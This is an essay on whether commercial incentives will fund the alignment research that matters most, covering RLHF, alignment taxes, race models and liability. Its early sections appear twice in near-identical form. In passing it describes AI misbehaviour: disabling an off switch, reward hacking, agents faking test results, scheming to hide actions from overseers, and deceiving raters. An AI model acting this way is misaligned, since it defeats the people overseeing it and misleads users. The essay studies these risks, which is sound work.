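# Will profit pay for the alignment research that matters most?

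## What is the argument that profit will pay for alignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. For example, a chess program that cheats by editing the record of the board is misaligned, while one that plays fairly and loses is only weak. Companies that sell AI systems do a good deal of alignment work, because a system that does what its users ask is a better product. The argument is that the profit motive will therefore take care of alignment, so universities, charities and governments can spend their money on problems that have no paying customers.

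The doubt is about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended aims in a way that causes very large or irreversible harm, including loss of human control. On the usual account, this could happen without any malice in the machine. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, traces the danger to objectives that do not quite match what people want, and compares the mistake to King Midas's wish. The machine pursues the objective it has, and if it can plan ahead, it will also tend to protect itself, whatever the objective is. A robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its own off switch. People can notice and correct a weak machine's objective, but if the machine can outthink its operators, the correction may come too late.

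### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, was the first technique to make alignment look like good business. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to tune GPT-3, which OpenAI had built to predict the next word of internet text, into a set of models called InstructGPT. By 2023 developers were using RLHF on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

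Predicting text and following instructions are different skills. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT started telling the story. GPT-3's response is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue, but it is useless to someone who wants a story.

The tuning had three steps, starting with demonstration. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the contractors and the rest from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers.

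Next came a reward model, a second model whose only job is to predict what people will prefer. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine competing answers from best to worst. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the gap between two scores translates into a probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

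Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the rankings as well as they can, but the fit cannot be perfect because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. The tuned model answered some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm shifted the model towards whatever scored well. Nobody read the answers at this stage, which is why the method is cheap. It is also where the method is exposed, since the model is now chasing a prediction of human approval, and a prediction has gaps. A model that earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend is reward hacking. To limit this the researchers made the model maximise

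$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *π* is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*<sub>demo</sub> is the probability that the model from the demonstration step would have given it. An answer that the earlier model would hardly ever have produced pays a penalty, and *β* sets how large the penalty is.

### What the tuning bought and what it cost

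Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues compared models of equal size, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but were no less biased.

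These numbers warrant some caution because most of the raters had also supplied the training data, although a new group of contractors showed about the same preferences. High ratings also don't show that customers will pay for a model. The closest thing to market evidence is OpenAI's later decision to make InstructGPT the default for customers of its API, the interface through which other businesses use its models. OpenAI announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and described it as the first time its alignment research had gone into its product.

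Aligning GPT-3 took little compute compared with training it. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. For the largest model, the demonstration step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models would be more cost-effective than training larger ones. The compute figures are for 2022 models and don't show what companies spend on tuning now.

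The first tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests of reading comprehension and translation. This is an example of an alignment tax, meaning what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a system aligned. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the last step of tuning. Their reason was commercial, since developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax and would then have an incentive to use capable but unaligned models.

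### The optimistic argument

With InstructGPT in view, the case for relying on profit is easy to write down.

1. Customers want AI systems that do what they ask, and they buy accordingly.
2. A system that misbehaves costs its maker sales.
3. Spending on alignment reduces misbehaviour, and costs less than the misbehaviour would.
4. So companies that want to make money will fund alignment.

In Quanta Magazine's interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. He said people would stop buying the robots after one or two such incidents, which gave the makers "a huge economic incentive to get it right". In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he made the stronger claim that one such incident would put the whole domestic robot industry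 out of business.

The example works because the owners know at once that something has gone wrong and what caused it. The harm, though horrible, leaves them able to return the robot and warn the neighbours. Russell did not claim that the incentive would carry over to more dangerous machines. Straight after the cat example, he asked whether systems that behave well would continue to do so as they became more intelligent, and answered that he didn't know. In an essay for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' writing, he listed economic incentives among five reasons for optimism, but admitted in the same passage that nobody yet understood to what extent greater competence might magnify small errors in a machine's values.

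The current version of the argument concerns AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, searching files and sending messages. An agent that misbehaves does more damage than a chatbot because it takes actions. A firm will hesitate to give its customer records to an agent that might leak them, or its software to an agent that makes a failing program look correct by writing the expected test results into the code. On this view, poor alignment limits sales of agents, perhaps more than any lack of skill, and whoever solves it will collect the revenue. Some people extend the argument to scheming, in which a model hides its aims or actions from its overseers to pursue those aims. They argue that businesses don't want models that deceive them, so they should pay for models that don't scheme.

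I find this more persuasive than the cat, since the buyers are businesses with lawyers and something to lose.

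## What is the argument that profit will pay for alignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. For example, a chess program that wins by editing the record of the board is misaligned, while one that loses because it plays badly is only weak. Companies that sell AI systems do a good deal of alignment work, since a system that does as its users ask is a better product. The argument is that the profit motive will therefore pay for alignment, so universities, charities and governments can spend their money on problems that have no paying customers.

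The doubt is about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended aims in a way that causes very large or irreversible harm, including loss of human control. The usual account traces this danger to objectives that do not quite match what people want, rather than to malice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, sets it out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and compares the mistake to King Midas's wish. A machine that can plan ahead will also tend to protect itself, whatever its objective. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. People notice and correct a bad objective in a weak machine, but if the machine can outthink its operators, the correction may come too late.

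### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, was the technique that first made alignment look like good business. By 2023 developers were using it on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). An earlier case began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had built to predict the next word of internet text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to tune it into a set of models called InstructGPT.

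Predicting text and following instructions are different skills. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT started telling the story. GPT-3's response was a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue, but it was useless to someone who wanted a story.

The tuning began with demonstrations. OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, whom it hired to write good answers to prompts. The prompts, about 13,000 in all, came partly from the contractors and partly from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers.

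Next came a reward model, a second model whose only job is to predict what people will prefer. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine competing answers from best to worst. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r$, and the gap between two scores translates into a probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

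Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the rankings as closely as possible. The fit cannot be perfect because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. The tuned model answered some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm shifted the model towards whatever scored well. Nobody had to rate the answers at this stage, which keeps the method cheap. It is also the method's weak point, since training now pushes the model towards a prediction of human approval, and a prediction has gaps. A model that earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend is reward hacking. To limit this, the researchers trained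 the model to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the probability that the model from the demonstration step would have given it. An answer that the earlier model would hardly ever have produced incurs a penalty, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is.

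### What the tuning bought and what it cost

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt containing examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect, but were no less biased.

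These ratings came mostly from the people who had supplied the training data, although a new group of contractors showed about the same preferences. The ratings also don't show whether customers would pay for the model. The closest thing to market evidence is that OpenAI then made InstructGPT the default for customers of its API, the interface through which other businesses use its models. OpenAI announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and described it as the first time its alignment research had gone into its product.

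Tuning took little compute compared with the original training. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine running for a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. For the largest model, the demonstration step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, which is about 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more money on aligning existing models would achieve more than spending it on larger ones. The compute figures are for models from 2022 and don't show what companies spend on tuning now.

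Tuning also made the first models worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation. This loss is an example of an alignment tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the last step of tuning. They worried that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and would then have an incentive to use capable but unaligned models.

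### The optimistic argument

With InstructGPT in view, the case for relying on profit is easy to write down.

1. Customers want AI systems that do what they ask, and they buy accordingly.
2. A system that misbehaves costs its maker sales.
3. Spending on alignment reduces misbehaviour, and costs less than the misbehaviour would.
4. So companies that want to make money will fund alignment.

In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. He said people would stop buying the robots after one or two such incidents, which gave "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He went further in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), writing that a single such incident would put the whole domestic robot industry out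 of business.

The example works because the owners know at once that something has gone wrong and what caused it, and they can still return the robot and warn the neighbours. Russell did not claim that the incentive would carry over to more dangerous machines. Straight after the cat example, he asked whether systems that behave well would continue to do so as they became more intelligent, and answered that he didn't know. In a piece for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays, he listed economic incentives among five reasons for optimism, just after admitting that nobody yet understood the extent to which greater competence might magnify small errors in a machine's values.

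The current version of the argument concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools to write and run code, search files and send messages. A misbehaving agent can do more damage than a misbehaving chatbot because it can act directly. A firm will hesitate to give its customer records to an agent that might leak them, or its software to an agent that makes a failing program look correct by writing the expected test results into the code. On this view, poor alignment limits sales of agents, perhaps more than any lack of skill, and whoever solves it will collect the revenue. Some people extend the argument to scheming, in which a model hides its aims or actions from its overseers to pursue those aims. They reason that businesses don't want models that deceive them, so they should pay for models that don't scheme.

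This argument is better than the one about the cat, since the buyers are businesses with a great deal to lose. But the record so far only partly fits it. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025) observed that coding agents had gone from niche to ubiquitous in under twelve months, while the same systems showed deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) severe enough to make developers roll models back. The rollbacks support premise 2, but if misbehaviour were the main limit on sales, agents should not have sold so well while misbehaving.

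The most far-reaching version of the argument is in *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay written soon after GPT-4 came out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The essay's author thinks the ability to align such a system could be the "binding constraint" on deploying it, because no board or government would accept a release with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. As a forecast about profit, this has two weaknesses. First, much of the pressure comes from public alarm and the state, so it depends on the alarm arriving in time, and the author expects the response to be clumsy. Second, the author urged companies to invest far more in aligning superhuman systems and complained that nobody was on top of the problem, which suggests that the profit incentive was not yet working.

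### The reply

Sceptics can accept most of this argument. But they say that customers pay companies to fix the failures customers see, and the worst failures may not be among them.

RLHF shows how a gap opens between what people want and what they reward, because its raters are in much the same position as customers. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. In another experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limit that better RLHF cannot remove, and a busy customer will hardly do better than a paid checker. Likewise, businesses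 may sincerely want agents that don't scheme, but a competent schemer looks like an honest agent, so they can reward only the appearance of honesty.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects trouble to be especially likely when AI systems go from less to more powerful than humans, because they then have far more options, including hiding what they do (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*). If he is right, a company could have years of satisfied customers and still know little about how its next system will behave.

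Some harms also fall on people who are not customers. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who has rated research areas by how far industry will solve them unprompted, argued in Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that human extinction from AI would most likely come about through externalities. InstructGPT is a small, mild example. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was following instructions even where harm could result, though to a paying customer this means the product is working.

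The optimists' best answer is that the same methods may fix both visible and hidden failures. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their work on current models did not address the problems specific to superhuman ones. They argued that it was still worth doing because it showed quickly what worked, and because several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a component. Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, has defended RLHF research at more length. The team also found that instruction-following carried over to French and computer code, both rare in the tuning data. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the researchers picked the illustrative prompts by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

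### Three claims in one

"Profit will pay for alignment" can mean that companies will fund some alignment work. InstructGPT alone nearly proves this, at least for one company. OpenAI paid for the research, which produced models that did better on its customers' tasks, and then shipped those models.

The argument can also mean that companies will fund enough alignment work, which the evidence from InstructGPT does not show. A company weighs its commercial payoff, the extra revenue or avoided loss it can expect from solving a problem. The most it can lose is its own business, but a catastrophe would harm everyone else too. Russell, who gave the cat example, now doubts that the incentive is large enough. According to Transformer, he thinks safe AI is possible but will not arrive without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk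 to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

The most demanding claim is that companies will fund the right part of alignment. This could be true if solving the problems behind catastrophic misalignment is profitable in itself, or if those problems can be solved by profitable tuning, the alignment training that a company would pay for because it improves the product. A large budget wouldn't guarantee this, because a company could spend more on alignment than on anything else and still miss the dangerous problems if it spent all the money on the failures that customers report.

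## When does a firm gain by paying for safety research?

A company can gain from safety research in two ways. The research may improve the product, and it may make a disaster less likely. Against these gains the company sets the price of the research and whatever it loses by releasing its system later. If it cares only about money, it should pay when

$$G + \Delta p \times L > C + D$$

where $G$ is the product gain, $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the research cuts the probability of a catastrophic failure, $L$ is what the company itself would lose in that failure, $C$ is the cost of the research and $D$ is the cost of the delay. A government deciding for everybody would use the same rule, but $L$ would be the whole of society's loss. It would also worry less about $D$, since a customer who goes to a rival during the delay is a loss to the company and hardly any loss to society.

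### An invented example

Suppose a project costs $200 million, the company is worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost society $8,000 trillion. None of these figures is an estimate. AI companies can be worth over $1 trillion, though. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The $8,000 trillion comes from valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each, which is low by the standards of rich countries' governments, and it leaves out everyone not yet born.

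Leaving aside product gain and delay, the company can lose $1 trillion, so the project pays for itself only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than $200 million divided by $1 trillion, which is 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. For society, the threshold is one chance in 40 million, so society would pay for a project 8,000 times less effective than the least effective one the company would pay for. If society's loss were a hundred times smaller, the gap would still be 80-fold.

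Suppose the company has another $200 million project, which makes its model more pleasant to use and brings in $300 million. The company funds it even though it doesn't reduce risk. A third project costs the same and brings in nothing, but cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The company turns it down because that cut is worth only $100 million to the company, though it is worth $800 billion to society.

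Many projects both bring in revenue and reduce risk. If a $200 million project brings in $150 million, the company needs only another $50 million of benefit, which it gets if the project cuts risk by 0.005 percentage points. People thinking mostly about sales can therefore end up funding an alignment windfall, a method that makes systems safer in the long run and also benefits the company now. Delay raises the risk cut needed. If the project has no product gain and holds up a release for a week, at a cost of $300 million, it has to cut risk by 0.05 percentage points to cover the total of $500 million.

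The rule also assumes that the company knows $\Delta p$, but nobody can measure whether a project has cut the probability of a catastrophe by 0.02 points or by 0.002. A trial with customers, by contrast, can show within weeks whether they like a new version of the model. A manager who has to defend a budget will probably trust the customer data more.

### Where the rule works fairly well

Firms profit from paying to prevent ordinary errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one case, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes hurt an agency's reputation, so it will spend money on training that makes them rarer. More safety training data lowers the cost of accidents, quickly at first and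 then slowly, and each agency stops buying data when the next example costs more than it saves.

In this model, competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its training improves the model that every agency uses but it earns only the access fees it can bargain for. If bargaining left it with half of the benefit, for example, a $200 million project would have to be worth $400 million to its customers for the supplier to break even.

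Tsoy's model covers only errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risk. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. So in the model, the supplier underspends even on the kind of safety that customers want.

### Why the company loses less than everyone else

Shareholders in a ruined company usually lose only their shares. A court can order the company to pay for the harm it has done, but it cannot collect more than the company owns. Lawyers and economists call a company that owes more than it can pay judgment-proof. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, further damage costs it nothing, so $L$ cannot exceed $1 trillion in the example, however many people die.

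This distorts which risks a company reduces, as well as how much it spends in total. Suppose one project removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion accident, and another removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Each is worth $1 billion to the company. If the accident project costs $900 million and the extinction project costs $1.1 billion, the company funds only the accident project. Small companies have even less to lose. A company worth $2 billion could justify spending $200 million only if that cut the risk by at least ten percentage points, so a struggling newcomer may be the most reckless.

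Some harms have no identifiable culprit. If several companies' agents trade in the same market and the market collapses, a court may never work out whose agent started it. Suppose the company expects to get the blame only a quarter of the time, and loses nothing otherwise. Its expected loss falls to a quarter of what it was, and the risk cut it needs to break even rises from 0.02 to 0.08 points. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint, describing firms that put unverified agents to work, keep the gains and spread the systemic risk over everybody else.

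One company's accident can also hurt other companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. A careful company that expects to suffer for a careless one's mistakes gains less from its own care, but it has a selfish reason to help rivals avoid accidents, for instance by publishing its safety methods.

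Publishing research can also make it unprofitable, because rivals can copy it. The project that brings in $300 million might earn that money evenly over a year. If rivals copied the method after three months and the advantage disappeared, the company would spend $200 million to earn $75 million, so it would drop the project. Copying is better for society because it makes every company's systems safer. Companies can protect some of their product gains by keeping methods secret, but that leaves rivals' systems as dangerous as before.

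### The alignment tax

The cost of the research and the delay, on the right-hand side of the rule, is part of the alignment tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with this tax. One is to persuade individual companies to pay it, or help groups of them coordinate to do so. The other is to reduce it through research on methods that are easier to align.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

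- A performance tax is what the model loses in ability compared with an unaligned version. In the decision rule it reduces $G$, and can make it negative.
- A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and human feedback that go into aligning the model. This is $C$.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. This gives rise to $D$.

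Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must write two answers for each task and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it does 1.3 times the work, so the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40% because it counts all four answers as extra, though one was needed anyway.

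Leike roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. That is well above tuning's share of the compute because it includes salaries, contractors and software. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, since the team could reuse code and data. He warned against expecting it to keep getting faster, because more capable models will eventually do work that people struggle to judge, and developers will then need new methods and equipment.

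InstructGPT's performance tax was mostly negative, because customers preferred the tuned model. Refusals and content rules may instead drive customers away. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and both rivals were more widely used. Leike noted that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market where customers can switch easily. Four years after InstructGPT, Anthropic was still warning investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

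Safety research also uses chips that could serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, examines how a company divides its computing among research on stronger models, safety research and paying customers. Anthropic has said that it draws on one pool of computing for all its work and that demand has historically exceeded supply. So the cost of safety research includes the revenue the company could have earned by selling that computing to customers.

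Gan describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Moving computing from customers to safety, most of it early, lowers that chance to 51%. It also reduces the value of the services customers receive over the scenario's 18 months by 11.5%.

These numbers come from a hypothetical scenario, but they suggest that the gap between private and social loss doesn't fully explain why a firm might not pay for safety research. A cut of 24 points is worth $240 billion to the scenario's trillion-dollar company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Six such quarters would bring in about $100 billion, and 11.5% of that is under $12 billion. Even if sales grew tenfold, a selfish company that believed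 in the scenario should pay. It would decline only if it thought the danger much smaller, or if it expected a rival to take its customers and use the money to get ahead.

### Races

A rival changes the decision because the firm can now lose by being careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the standard model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has some level of capability and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus $s$. The firm with the highest score wins, and the winner's $s$ is the probability that no disaster follows. Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm. A rival's safe win is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is how much the firm minds losing. A disaster is worth 0.

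Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by $\Delta$. If the leader picks safety $s$, the rival can accept defeat, which is worth $(1-e)s$ to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$ and win, which is worth about $s - \Delta$. The leader stays in front only if the rival would rather lose:

$$(1-e)s \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{so} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

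With a lead of 0.2 and an $e$ of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If firms care only about winning, $e$ is 1 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If they hardly mind losing, so that $e$ is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. The leader accepts the risk of losing everything in a disaster because, if it were more cautious, a rival with even less safety would win.

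The model has one round, but real companies can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Running ahead of that knowledge exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when the danger is low, and when it is high they slow to the pace of safety research without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

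Suppose two tied firms would see profits grow 20% a year at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Slowing down to keep pace with safety lowers their profit growth by ten percentage points a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they are better off slowing down together only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. These numbers are invented, but the comparison has the same form with any others. The firms weigh the chance of disaster against their own growth and don't count the deaths of other people.

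Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer gap between internal use and release lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would like to stop if, and only if, their rivals stop. It finds that when these firms can't monitor each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit.

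In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a game are very different from a company's board, but the result fits the models.

The most detailed attempt to quantify the race is Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the scenario described above with three competing labs. The labs finish in 18 months, while a common limit on research would extend that to 69 months. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, the accumulated danger of catastrophe, before a lab will accept the delay. Labs acting together would want a reduction of about 0.25 points, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab that counts only its own third of the danger would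 want 0.75. The racing labs want 8.3, and Gan attributes the increase from 0.75 to the prize for arriving first.

Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing into research on stronger models, and sets the pull of that prize to produce that share rather than measuring it. If labs are racing because they don't believe in the danger, the model would wrongly attribute their racing to the prize. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the assumed full-speed risk. Averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, the share is about 65% when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% when that risk is 25%. The rest comes from labs ignoring the danger they impose on one another.

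Cheaper safety methods may not reduce risk if companies respond by moving faster. If a discovery halves the danger at any given speed and companies then go twice as fast, the risk may end up where it started, and if they go faster than that, it may rise. Fudenberg and Koh's results are more encouraging because quicker progress in safety makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but racing can survive in their model even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In Gan's scenario, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common limit on research.

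### Would the people in charge pay anyway?

A company's owners and staff would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but counting their lives only slightly lowers the risk cut required to justify the research. Suppose 5,000 of them each value their own life and those of three relatives at $10 million apiece. That adds $200 billion to the company's $1 trillion loss, and the required risk cut falls from 0.02 points to about 0.017. Society's threshold is still thousands of times lower.

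In a race, even this incentive may disappear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares what a firm gets by deploying a dangerous system first with what it gets by letting a rival do so. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the decision, and executives who are terrified of a catastrophe may still deploy. This holds only if the rival's system is equally dangerous and the rival is certain to deploy it. If holding back would make the rival hold back too, the risk of catastrophe affects the decision again.

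A better reply is that founders may care about other people. If a founder weights strangers' losses at just 1% of the company's own, the loss they consider rises from $1 trillion to $81 trillion, and the risk reduction needed to justify the research falls to about 0.00025 percentage points. On the decision rule alone, a mildly altruistic founder would fund most of the research that a selfish one rejects.

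Anthropic has tried to write such motives into its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But the duty to balance sets no specific weights for these interests, so a board could satisfy it with a small safety budget or a large one.

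Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The seven founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times. That gives them a strong reason to keep the company growing, although people that wealthy can also afford to act on their principles.

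Altruism can even speed up a race, because a founder who thinks rivals are careless may conclude that the responsible thing is to beat them. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A firm that believes this may see winning as a way to make AI safer.

### Moving the loss back onto the firm

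If the trouble is that $L$ is too small, the law could make it larger. Ordinary lawsuits can do this for accidents that a company survives. They fail for the worst case, because after an extinction nobody remains to sue or to pay. *Strategic Preemption* therefore proposes taking a deposit before deployment. A firm that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit, whether or not anything goes wrong. The firm goes first only if the value of the market exceeds

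$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)K}{\pi(1-2S)}$$

where $I$ is the investment, $K$ the deposit, $\pi$ the probability that the system is safe, and $S$ the share of the market that goes to whoever comes second. With a $100 billion investment, a 90% chance of safety and a 30% share for the runner-up, the firm goes ahead once the market is worth about $278 billion. A $500 billion deposit raises that to $417 billion. These figures are only illustrations. The scheme also needs an inspector who can tell a safe system from one that merely looks safe.

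Insurance would spread the cost of accidents and add private inspection of firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance should be compulsory because insurers would require minimum precautions. But the result depends heavily on liability law, and many firms probably fear falling behind competitors more than a rare lawsuit. Insurers also have limited funds. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Compulsory insurance could still help with medium-sized disasters, and with the worst ones if they have the same causes.

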